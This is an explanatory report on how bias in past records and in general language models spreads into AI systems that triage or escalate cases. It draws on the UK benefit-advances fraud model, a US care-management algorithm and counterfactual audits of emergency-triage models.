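# How bias in historical records spreads through AI systems that sort and escalate cases

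## What sorting and escalation systems do, and what bias in them means

Organisations that receive more cases than they can examine closely have to sort them first. An emergency department ranks patients by urgency, a benefits office picks out claims to check, and a child-welfare hotline decides which reports need a visit. This is usually called triage, from the French *trier*, to sort. The term comes from wartime medicine, where doctors short of supplies had to separate the wounded who needed treatment at once from those who could wait. The practice has since spread well beyond medicine. *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 234 papers on sorting software faults. One software project, Mozilla, handles about 300 bug reports a day.

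Computers now do part of this work. A categorisation model gives each incoming case a class, a priority level or a risk score. It leaves some cases in the ordinary queue and escalates others. Escalation can mean more help (urgent care, a specialist) or more scrutiny (a fraud check, a welfare investigation). Many of these models learn from records of past cases. If the people who made those records treated some groups unfairly, the model can repeat that unfairness when it sorts new cases.

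### One case, from intake to record

Universal Credit is the main UK benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. New claimants who cannot cover their bills before the first payment can ask for an advance on it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) granted 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. A model checks requests for signs of fraud. DWP has described the model in a fairness assessment (July 2025) and a transparency record (December 2025), both titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*. DWP withholds the number of requests the model scores. The campaign group Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* puts the number at almost a million a year.

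Suppose a woman who has just lost her job asks for an advance. At intake, the benefit's computer system passes the details of her claim to the model in real time. The model returns a score, which is the probability that her request is fraudulent. If the score is above a cut-off, the request is classed as high risk. If it is below the cut-off and no other fraud control flags her request, she will typically get the money the same day. If it is above, a DWP employee looks at the evidence and approves or refuses the request. The employee does not see the score, and DWP mixes in a control group of other requests so that the employee cannot tell which ones the model flagged. The decision then goes on file.

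Other systems arrange the steps differently. A triage nurse puts a patient straight into a category, with no visible score. Zhao and colleagues describe four phases for software faults: cleaning up the reports and merging duplicates, ranking them, assigning each to someone who can fix it, and drawing lessons afterwards. But the basic process is much the same, and past outcomes still feed back into it. DWP used the outcomes of earlier advances to define what its model tries to predict, and decisions recorded now may likewise become training data.

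It helps to separate the model's part from everyone else's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between a prediction, a recommendation, a decision and its execution. In the advances case, the score is a prediction, the referral is roughly a recommendation to look closer, the refusal is a decision, and withholding the money is its execution. Unfairness can enter at any of these points. The same refusal can result when a fair model refers a claimant to an unfair reviewer, or when an unfair model refers a claimant to a reviewer who accepts its errors.

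### Escalation to help and escalation to scrutiny

In an emergency department, patients want to be escalated. Triage scales commonly run from level 1, for someone who needs resuscitation immediately, to level 5, for someone who is not urgent. According to *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025), undertriage, which means assigning a level that is not urgent enough, can delay treatment and raise the risk of death, while overtriage uses up staff and beds that other patients need. Overtriage therefore mostly harms people other than the patient who was ranked too high.

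Human triage was flawed before AI arrived. Roughly 80% to 94% of US emergency departments use a triage scale called the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million visits, which found that staff mistriaged about a third of patients in the two most urgent levels. Black men were 41% more likely to be undertriaged than white women.

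For someone asking for a benefit advance, by contrast, escalation is a burden, and it harms the honest claimants whom the model flags. DWP regards this burden as small, citing a median delay of one day for requests that the model flagged and staff then approved, compared with a median of zero for requests that no control picked out. That is a fair point about the typical case, but the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and people ask for advances because they are short of money now. A reviewer can also refuse an honest request by mistake, which is worse than a delay.

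Whom a biased score hurts depends on what escalation leads to. If a hospital's model consistently scores one group too high, members of that group get faster care than their condition warrants, and patients from the other group wait longer. If a fraud unit's model makes the same error, more of the group's honest members come under suspicion.

Some systems do both at once. In a Targeted Case Review, DWP checks whether a person's Universal Credit is correct. A case at risk of being wrong may involve overpayment, underpayment or fraud, according to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, so the review can help claimants who have been underpaid. DWP is now testing an AI model to choose claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A month earlier, the department had told a member of parliament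 that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The two statements are compatible, since a review is not an investigation, but the word "directly" matters because a review can turn up suspected fraud.

### Rules, trained scores and general language models

The oldest kind of automatic sorting uses rules that people write, such as "if a server stops responding, raise an alert" or "if the patient is not breathing, assign level 1." Anyone with access to the rules can read them, and any unfairness in them comes from whoever wrote them. Trendall (2026) recounts in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that DWP used a blunt rule before it had its model: everyone who wanted an advance had to attend a face-to-face meeting. The rule singled nobody out, but it burdened every honest claimant with an appointment.

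Developers train a risk score on old cases instead of writing its rules themselves. Each case has features, which are what the organisation knew when the case came in, and a label, which is the recorded outcome that the model is to predict. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, found that DWP trained its algorithm on historical claimant data and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*.

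DWP keeps its model's design secret, but training a textbook version works as follows. The program gives each old case a probability *p* of fraud. The penalty is −ln(*p*) if the case's label is "fraud" and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is "not fraud". For a case labelled "fraud", the penalty is about 0.1 if *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 if *p* is 0.1. The program adjusts the weight it gives each feature to reduce the total penalty, and repeats this many times. It then applies the final weights to people it has no label for.

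Nothing in that procedure tests whether a label was true. If caseworkers once refused honest people who had moved house several times, the program can reduce its penalty by giving frequent movers high scores, and its accuracy, measured against those labels, improves.

Developers train general language models, the kind behind chatbots, on enormous amounts of text and not for any particular office or hospital. A user then gives the model a triage note and asks for a triage level. The organisation needs no labelled records of its own, so its past decisions do not have to enter the model. The model relies instead on what it learned in its general training.

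How well these systems perform depends on the model and on how performance is measured. *Development and Comparative Evaluation of Three Artificial Intelligence Models (NLP, LLM, JEPA)* (2025) compared three AI designs with nurses on seven months of emergency data, and ranked the design that used a large language model first and the nurses last. The study was a retrospective proof of concept and its ranking uses a composite of several statistics, so it is better evidence that the designs differ than that a hospital should switch to one. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of five general language models, treated the triage level assigned by humans as correct. The most accurate model, Gemini-3-Flash, matched that level exactly in 44.3% of cases, though all five were within one level in more than 82% of cases.

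### Four outcomes and the rates they give

In any sorting system, a yes-or-no decision about escalation has four possible outcomes. A true positive is a case that needed escalation and was escalated. A false positive is a case that was escalated but didn't need to be. A false negative is a case that needed escalation but wasn't escalated, and a true negative is a case that didn't need escalation and wasn't escalated. The table uses invented numbers for two groups of 1,000 cases each.

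| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 120 | 160 |
| False negatives | 80 | 40 |
| False positives | 80 | 160 |
| True negatives | 720 | 640 |
| **Base rate** | 20% | 20% |
| **Share escalated** | 20% | 32% |
| **False positive rate** | 10% | 20% |
| **False negative rate** | 40% | 20% |
| **Precision** | 60% | 50% |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome in question is true. In group A, that is 120 plus 80 out of 1,000, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of cases belonging in the ordinary queue that the model escalates, which is 80 out of 800, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of cases needing escalation that the model fails to escalate, which is 80 out of 200, or 40%. Precision is the share of escalated cases that should have been escalated, which is 120 out of 200, or 60%.

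Both groups have the same base rate, so there is no good reason for the model to escalate more of group B. If the table describes a fraud check, an innocent person in group B is twice as likely to come under suspicion as an innocent person in group A. If the same numbers describe emergency triage, group A is worse off, because the model misses 40% of group A's urgent patients and only 20% of group B's.

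Data from real systems are rarely complete enough to fill in the whole table. DWP publishes ratios that compare groups on how often the model refers a request and how often those referrals are correct (precision). In 2024–25 the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and the referrals were correct 0.97 times as often, a difference from 1 that chance could explain. Equal precision does not mean an equal burden on innocent people, because a group that is referred more often also has more wrong referrals per request. Suppose the model refers 10 in every 1,000 requests from UK nationals and staff approve half of them, so 5 people are checked unnecessarily. With 2.27 times the referrals and about the same precision, 1,000 requests from non-UK nationals produce about 11 unnecessary checks.

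The model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but its referrals of the older group were correct only 0.58 times as often. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and said it would retrain it. It kept using the model in the meantime, arguing that a person makes every decision and that the model finds fraud about three times as efficiently as random selection.

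The empty cells are mostly for people the model did not flag. DWP sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests to look for missed fraud, but its assessment gives no false negative rates by group. The department also does not know the base rate precisely. Its most senior official told Parliament in a letter that it has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). In these figures, "correct" means only that an employee refused to pay.

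### Three meanings of bias

In its loosest sense, "bias" means a difference in outcomes, such as a model escalating 32% of one group and 20% of another. The 2.27 ratio for non-UK nationals is a figure of this sort. Such figures are easy to compute because they don't require knowing who was actually guilty or ill, but for the same reason they prove little by themselves. A hospital that gives urgent care to more 80-year-olds than 20-year-olds doesn't need to justify the difference. DWP makes a related argument that because fraudsters lie about their circumstances, their requests may resemble honest requests from a group whose members are no more likely than anyone else to commit fraud. DWP may well be right, but this would also mean that honest people in that group are escalated more often because their requests look like fraudulent ones.

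Checking what goes into the model does not settle the matter either. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU and some other European citizens in the UK, looked into complaints about the advances model. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it reports that it is satisfied, based on classified information, that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". Outsiders cannot check this, but it is consistent with the 2.27 figure, because a model that never sees nationality can still refer foreigners more often if other details of their claims differ.

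Bias can also mean a difference in error rates, such as the 10% and 20% false positive rates in the table. This is closer to what people object to, because it compares innocent people with innocent people, or urgent patients with urgent patients. But it is harder to measure, because one needs a trustworthy record of who deserved escalation and must know which group each person belongs to. Too few of the claimants flagged by the advances model had answered DWP's optional equality questions, so age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could test. There are also several error rates to choose from, and they can conflict.

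The remaining meaning of bias comes from statistics, which separates systematic error from noise. Systematic error recurs in the same direction whenever the same kind of case appears. Noise is variation between judgments of the same case that has no consistent direction, as when two nurses read one chart and disagree. *EQUITRIAGE* tested whether models changed their answers when only the patient's gender in a case description changed. Nemotron-3-Super changed its answer 43.8% of the time, with only a weak lean against men. DeepSeek-V3.1 was far less erratic, changing its answer in only 12.0% of cases, but its bias was clearer because those changes left women with the less urgent level about twice as often as men.

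An error can also be systematic without favouring any group. All five models in that audit underused level 1. Gemini-3-Flash assigned it to 1.6% of patients, while human staff had assigned it to 16.8%. This is dangerous for any patient who needs resuscitation.

From here on, "bias" without qualification means systematic error that works against the members of a group, through too little escalation when escalation brings help or too much when it brings scrutiny. A gap in outcomes or measured error rates can be evidence of bias, but it is called a gap here until it is shown to come from repeated mistakes in one direction.

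## How past decisions and spending become the model's target

A model trained on old cases learns to predict their labels, whatever those labels measure. Unfairness in an organisation's records can reach the model in three ways. The label may be a biased human decision. It may be a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the organisation cares about, but does so less accurately for some groups. Or the label may be sound while the rest of the file is less complete for one group.

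### From the record to the model

Suppose 100 men and 100 women arrive at an emergency department with the same chest pain and the same vital signs, and nurses class 70 of the men and 60 of the women as urgent. The nurses often disagree with each other, and nobody could tell from a single chart whether a decision was unfair. The training procedure described earlier gives the smallest total penalty when the predicted probability for a set of identical cases equals the share of them labeled urgent, so the model learns to predict 0.7 for the men and 0.6 for the women. Training averages out the disagreement among nurses but preserves the ten-point difference between the sexes.

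Proxies come in because organisations often cannot record the thing they want to predict. A hospital wants to know who will be ill and has a file of bills. A court wants to know who will commit a crime and has a file of arrests. A proxy that falls short by the same amount for everyone does little harm to a ranking, since the order of the cases stays the same. The trouble starts when it falls short by more for one group. (A related gap, known as selective labels, arises when an organisation records outcomes only for the cases it acted on.)

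Incomplete records cause a different problem. Jeremiah Hinson, an emergency physician at Johns Hopkins who helped develop a triage model, told Brooks (2024), in *Triage*, that if one ethnic group's lists of known conditions have more missing entries, the model may predict more accurately for white patients. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, studied 5.3 million emergency visits in northern California. The score they wanted to use to summarise a patient's other illnesses was missing for about 18% of visits, mostly by people who did not belong to the health plan that ran the hospitals. The researchers filled the gaps with the median score and marked them as filled. If a triage model does the same and has no other information about a very sick patient, it will treat that patient as having average health.

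Hinson's team checks its model for this and has found its predictions equally accurate across groups. That is reassuring about missing inputs but less reassuring about the labels, because the check measures accuracy against what the hospital recorded.

### Perfect prediction of the wrong quantity

The proxy problem fits in two lines:

recorded label = true need − gap for the person's group

true need = recorded label + gap for the person's group

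If a model predicts the recorded label without error, its score differs from true need by the same gap as the label does. Two people with the same score then differ in true need by exactly the difference between their groups' gaps. Better data or a cleverer algorithm cannot shrink that difference, because the model has no prediction error left to remove.

Suppose two patients are equally ill, and each would ordinarily need $10,000 of care a year. The patient from group A gets all of it. The patient from group B has trouble reaching a clinic and gets $8,000, a gap of $2,000. A model that predicts spending perfectly scores them at 10,000 and 8,000. If the hospital offers extra help to everyone who scores at least 10,000, the first patient qualifies. With the same $2,000 gap, the second would qualify only if they were ill enough to need $12,000 of care.

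An ordinary accuracy test won't catch this bias. Developers hold back some of the old cases and compare the model's predictions with their labels, but those labels contain the same gap. The model will pass even if the developers run the test separately for each group. Finding the bias requires a second measure of need that does not come from the label.

### The care-management study

Such measurements are rare, so a 2019 study became the standard reference. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the inputs and scores of a commercial algorithm used at a large US academic hospital, along with the patients' later medical records. Health systems use such algorithms to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. The places are expensive, so the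 hospital wants to give them to the patients who will benefit most, and it assumes these are the sickest. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data on patients' age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not their race. It produced a risk score from these data, and its training label was each patient's total medical cost in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified to be considered for the programme, and the hospital referred those above the 55th to their primary-care doctor, who decided whether the programme would help.

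Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm looked fair, or even slightly generous to Black patients. Black patients' average score was at the 52nd percentile and white patients' at the 50th. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but almost 18% of those above the top cut-off. The algorithm also did its stated job well. Its score was calibrated for cost, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same spending in both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059.

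The researchers then compared how ill people were at the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. These measurements matter because a count of diagnoses depends on doctors having made them, while a blood test is harder to distort once someone has taken it.

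The gap in the formula above explains this. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients. Spending on Black patients was lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and time off work, and to discrimination by doctors and patients' distrust of them, but their data could not separate these causes.

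To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated replacing white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. Black patients then made up 46.5% of the patients who automatically qualified, up from 17.7%. The 46.5% is a benchmark for the size of the bias, and a real model would probably not reach it, because the simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance. It also measured need by the number of chronic conditions, which is only one of several reasonable measures.

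In a further experiment, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, still without race, and changed only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Black patients' share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
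|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but the differences in performance were modest, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could have defended any of the three labels. The choice of label had a larger effect on who got help, with Black patients' share nearly doubling between the top row of the table and the bottom one.

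Doctors' judgment made little difference to the share of Black patients in the programme, which was 19.2%. If the hospital had enrolled people at random within each score level, the share would have been 18.3%.

Predicting cost made sense because the programme exists partly to save money, insurers already hold clean cost data, and sicker people cost more on average. Obermeyer and colleagues cite an actuarial review that judged the field's ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. An algorithm built this way could harm Black patients without anyone intending it or being careless by the industry's standards.

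### What has happened since

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients, and got the same result. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. In a first trial of relabelling as a remedy, the maker and the researchers used a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

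*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, offers a measure called AEq that could in principle let developers spot a bad label before they build a product. It is based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. When the label was total cost, the Black and white patients whom a model put in the high-risk group differed by 0.47 on this measure, far more than chance would explain. The study found no significant difference in the high-risk group when chronic conditions were the label. Among low-risk patients, however, the racial differences remained significant with every label tested, so a health label doesn't make the two groups alike across the whole range of scores.

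The problem remains unsolved in Medicare Advantage, the private-plan branch of the US public insurance programme for older people. Medicare Advantage spends more than $450 billion a year, and an algorithm adjusts what each plan receives according to how much its members are likely to cost. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) proposes two replacement algorithms that would direct spending more fairly to minority populations. The stakes are larger than in any one hospital's programme because the payments affect which patients a plan can afford to serve well.

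### Why deleting the group variable does not remove the bias

The care-management algorithm did not use race as an input, and the model that checks benefit advances in the UK reportedly does not use nationality. Both still produced gaps between groups because other features carry much of the same information.

Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 claimants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and 10% of each group actually commit fraud. Past caseworkers recorded group A correctly but wrongly marked a further 10% of group B as fraudulent, so the labels show 10% for A and 20% for B. The developer deletes the group variable but leaves in the postcode, which still indicates group because the two groups live mostly in different places.

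| | Postcode 1 | Postcode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants from group A | 800 | 200 |
| Claimants from group B | 200 | 800 |
| Cases labelled as fraud | 80 + 40 = 120 | 20 + 160 = 180 |
| Score the model learns | 12% | 18% |

The model now scores everyone in postcode 1 at 12% and everyone in postcode 2 at 18%. The average score is 13.2% for group A and 16.8% for group B, so deleting the variable has reduced the difference from 10 points to 3.6. The 200 members of group A who live in postcode 2 now also get the higher score. If the office investigates everyone who scores above 15%, it will investigate 80% of group B and 20% of group A, although the two groups are equally honest.

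Real files contain many such features. First language, type of housing, employer and number of previous addresses may each be only weak evidence of a person's group, but together they can identify it quite well, and the difference in average scores then rises back towards the original 10 points. The developer can't delete everything that correlates with the group, because some of those features also help to predict the real target.

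The care-management model could reproduce the racial gap in spending without inferring which patients were Black, because it had each patient's past costs. People who had received too little care one year would tend to receive too little the next, so low past costs could lead the model to predict low future costs.

Removing race from a model's inputs may sometimes make its bias worse. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, a study of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, raises the possibility that a model without race will underestimate minority patients' risk more than a model with it, because the remaining variables do not fully capture how racism affects people's use of health care. A developer can test whether this happens in a given system by training the model with and without race.

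*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives a more general result about which features to leave out. In its example, a court wants to predict crime but has to use arrests as the label. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so that person's record suggests fewer actual crimes. If neighbourhood has little influence on crime itself, that person is less likely than the other to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses neighbourhood as a feature will therefore predict arrests better and crimes worse.

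Their rule is that a developer should leave out a feature if, with the other features held fixed, it correlates positively with the proxy and negatively with the true outcome, or the other way round. (The proof for a single feature assumes that the prediction is linear in that feature.) If the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the usual advice to include more information still holds. The rule is hard to apply because a developer can calculate a feature's correlation with arrests from the data, but its correlation with crime depends on crimes that nobody recorded. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 real felony arrest cases, they had to simulate the true offending under a range of assumptions. A developer also has to make an assumption about how the records came about, and may get it wrong.

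### What models learn from triage nurses

In emergency triage, the usual label is a human decision, the level a nurse assigned, rather than a proxy such as spending. There is good evidence that these decisions differ between groups. Sax and colleagues, whose study provided the earlier figures on human mistriage, judged each nurse's decision by what happened to the patient next. They listed treatments that indicate a critical illness, such as a transfusion or a breathing tube, and counted the types of resources each visit used. If a nurse placed a patient at level 3 and the patient then needed one of the most critical treatments, they counted the patient as undertriaged.

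By this standard, staff at the 21 hospitals misjudged 32% of visits, overtriaging 28.9% and undertriaging 3.3%. After adjustment for age, vital signs, other illnesses and other factors, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than white patients and a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage. Because both risks were higher, part of the disparity is lower accuracy for Black patients rather than a consistent bias in one direction. A model trained on these decisions would average out errors that cancel among similar patients, but it would learn any consistent bias that remains, such as a tendency to place a certain kind of seriously ill Black patient one level too low.

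Other studies mostly agree on the direction of the racial gap. In *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*, Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) studied 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments. Black and Hispanic patients tended to get less urgent triage levels than white patients, but doctors then evaluated them more intensively for the same main symptoms, which suggests that their triage levels had not been urgent enough. In *Delays in Wait Times and Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language*, Carreras Tartak (2025) found that Black and Hispanic patients, and patients who preferred a language other than English, waited longer for a doctor.

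Undertriage does not always differ much by race. In 74,564 visits by children with behavioural-health problems, *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* found almost the same undertriage rate for Black children (8.3%) as for white children (8.5%). The rate differed more by language, at 10.4% for families who preferred Spanish and 8.3% for those who preferred English. The bias a model picks up may therefore depend on which hospital and which kind of patient its training data came from.

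*Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) trained models to see what they would absorb, which none of these earlier studies did. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) four existing language models on Bordeaux University Hospital's emergency records. The hospital's own triage decisions served as labels, so the models learned from them, unlike a general chatbot given a triage note. The researchers then changed the patient's sex in the notes, left the clinical facts alone and asked the models for a new triage level. A test that changes only a person's group is called a counterfactual test.

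The records covered more than 480,000 visits between 2013 and 2021. Inserm, the French health research institute that took part, reports in its statement *Cognitive biases in healthcare* (2025) that about 5% of women's cases were rated less critical than the same case presented as a man's, and 1.8% were rated more critical. For men, 3.7% were rated more critical and 2.9% less. The bias was weaker when the nurse had more experience.

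A second study, *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), used stricter methods and found a smaller effect. The researchers kept 144,888 adult visits from 2016 to 2021. They removed cases such as pregnancy, where changing the sex would make no sense, and patients at level 1, whom staff often rush past triage. They trained a model on half of the visits and tested it on the other half. A separate language model rewrote each test case with the opposite sex, changing both the data field and the wording of the notes.

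The predicted level changed in 8.4% of the Bordeaux pairs, but most changes offset each other. When a man's case was rewritten as a woman's, 4.9% of predictions became less urgent and 3.6% more urgent. When a woman's case was rewritten as a man's, 4.6% became more urgent and 3.8% less urgent. The same documented case was about 1.1% more likely to get a less urgent level when the patient was female. The researchers repeated the exercise with records from a Boston hospital, using 38,216 visits for training and as many for testing. The net shifts there also disadvantaged women and were larger, 2.0% in one direction of rewriting and 2.5% in the other.

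To test whether the model learned this bias from the nurses' decisions or from the general text it was first trained on, Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained another model only on the Bordeaux records. In that model, switching the patient to female lowered the urgency more often than switching to male did, by 1.0 percentage points, compared with 1.1 in the fine-tuned model. On the matching measure for raised urgency, its effect was weaker, at 0.4 points against 1.0, and only just distinguishable from chance. So general text may add something, but the hospital's records seem to account for much of the bias. The shift was also clear in cases that female nurses had triaged and close to zero in those that male nurses had, which would be odd if the model itself were the source of the bias. The researchers warn against drawing psychological conclusions from that difference.

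The researchers' main caveat is that no gold standard exists for correct triage. The test shows that the model assigns different triage levels to the same notes depending on the patient's sex, but it can't show which level was right or whether any patient was harmed. Nurses also see and hear things that they don't record in the notes, and the model may exaggerate what it learned from the nurses. The researchers extrapolated their result to about 110,000 less urgent assignments a year for women across France, but advised readers to give that number little practical weight. They want clinicians who don't know the patient's sex to triage the same notes again.

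Women in the Californian data had a 19% *lower* risk of undertriage than men, which is another reason for caution. Both findings can be true, because the hospitals are in different countries and Sax and colleagues inferred need from the treatment patients received. If doctors treat some seriously ill women less intensively than equally ill men, this method will miss some women whom triage nurses ranked too low. Treatment would then have the same weakness as cost as a proxy for need.

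Another result from Boston qualifies the earlier point about deleting the group variable. Guerra-Adames and colleagues removed the sex field, rewrote the notes in neutral language and retrained the model. The original model had rated men as slightly more urgent than women, by an average of 0.033 of a level. After retraining, the difference was 0.0005, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the model agreed with the nurses about as well as before. Deletion worked here, apparently because the bias came through explicit mentions of sex and few other features revealed a patient's sex. In the chest-pain example, a model that cannot tell the men from the women would give all 200 patients a score of 0.65. But the researchers had to rewrite every note, they tested the method only on the Boston data, and equal averages do not show that the levels were correct.

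## How general language models sort people differently

The models trained on the Bordeaux and Boston records learned from those hospitals' own decisions. A hospital or call centre that instead adopts a general language model to avoid repeating its own past biases may still inherit others from the human-written text the model learned from.

### Where the associations come from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in its training text. If documents that mention homelessness also tend to mention psychiatric care, training can make "mental health" more probable after "homeless" because this reduces prediction error. The training procedure doesn't distinguish medical facts from stereotypes, or from true patterns that are irrelevant to a particular patient. When a nurse later asks the model about a homeless patient, the same probabilities influence its answer.

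Asking a model to invent patients can reveal these associations. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) analysed 8,289 cases of hypertension, diabetes and hepatitis B invented by three Chinese models. About 79% of Ernie's hypertension patients were men, compared with 42% in national data. Of Qwen's hepatitis B patients, 92% were highly educated, compared with 22% in reality. For hypertension, the models erred in opposite directions on ethnicity. Qwen's patients included about twice the real share of ethnic minorities, and Baichuan's included none.

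Developers then tune the model, often by asking people to rate its answers and adjusting it towards the answers they prefer. Tuning can suppress prejudiced answers, but Liu and colleagues warn that it can also introduce the raters' own biases. Tuning might also overcorrect, which would explain some odd results below, though nobody has yet shown that it does.

An association affects how a model sorts a case only if something in the case triggers it. The case may state the person's ethnicity, or a name, dialect, address or lack of insurance may hint at it. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found models biased against people who write in African American English. An organisation can delete the ethnicity field from a form, but a caller's dialect is harder to remove. Lee and colleagues also note that hospitals rarely publish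 their triage customs, and that staff learn them on the job. A general model has therefore probably not been trained on the local rules, so its general associations may have more influence on how it sorts cases.

### Changing one detail and asking again

Researchers look for such effects with counterfactual tests like the one on the Bordeaux records. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) started with 500 invented emergency cases, including one about a 45-year-old with lower back pain after lifting a heavy box.

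The researchers kept one version of each case with no social background and wrote 23 others, each with one added description, such as Black, low-income, unhoused or gay. The symptoms, examination and vital signs stayed the same. They asked nine models four multiple-choice questions: whether the case was urgent, which tests to run, whether to admit the patient, and whether a mental health assessment was needed. They compared each answer with the answer for the version without a background.

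For the patient with back pain, at least five of the nine models did not recommend a mental health assessment in the plain version but did when the patient was gay, bisexual, non-binary or transgender. Two physicians who reviewed the case found no clinical reason for the assessment. The models also recommended it when the patient was heterosexual. Mentioning sexuality at all therefore seems to have changed the answer in this case, and comparing gay with heterosexual patients might have shown no difference.

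A single changed answer proves little, so researchers average over many cases. For each pair of versions, the shift is

shift = level with the added detail − level without it

If adding a detail to 100 cases moves ten patients up one level and ten down one level, the average shift is zero, but the average size of the shift, ignoring its direction, is 0.2. The average size shows that the detail affects the model, but only the average shift can reveal a bias in one direction.

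A good test also needs controls. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, ran the same children's emergency cases five times through each of ten open models. They dropped one model because it gave the same answer all five times in fewer than 4% of cases, so any shift in its answers could have been chance. They also checked that two of the models could respond to medically relevant details, since a model that put every child at level 3 would pass a counterfactual test. When they added that the child was having a seizure, Qwen2.5-7B moved 86% of cases to a more urgent level.

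Their results for that model also show why the choice of comparison matters. Each row of the table gives the effect of adding one phrase to 352 cases, compared with adding nothing. The model had instructions to ignore all of the added details.

| Added detail | Became less urgent | Became more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
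| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% |

Adding that a child is Black changed 19% of the model's answers, and adding that a child is white changed 16%, with a similar split between more and less urgent levels. Most of this was a reaction to having any extra line in the note. But mentioning stable housing and mentioning homelessness moved the answers in opposite directions, so the model gave children with stable homes systematically less urgent levels than homeless children with the same symptoms.

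### Emergency patients

Omar and colleagues later enlarged their study for publication in *Nature Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the final version tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. All nine models changed some recommendations depending on the patient's background. They recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and no further tests more often for low-income patients. This is what one would expect if the models had absorbed existing inequality in care.

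The earlier version, with 500 cases, gives a better idea of how large the differences are. On triage urgency, the average gap between a group and the plain version of the case was between 0.7% and 2.3% of the scale, depending on the model. The models rated Black, Native American, unhoused and transgender patients as urgent more often, by less than two percentage points. By contrast, human triage staff in the studies described earlier mostly underestimated how urgent Black patients' cases were.

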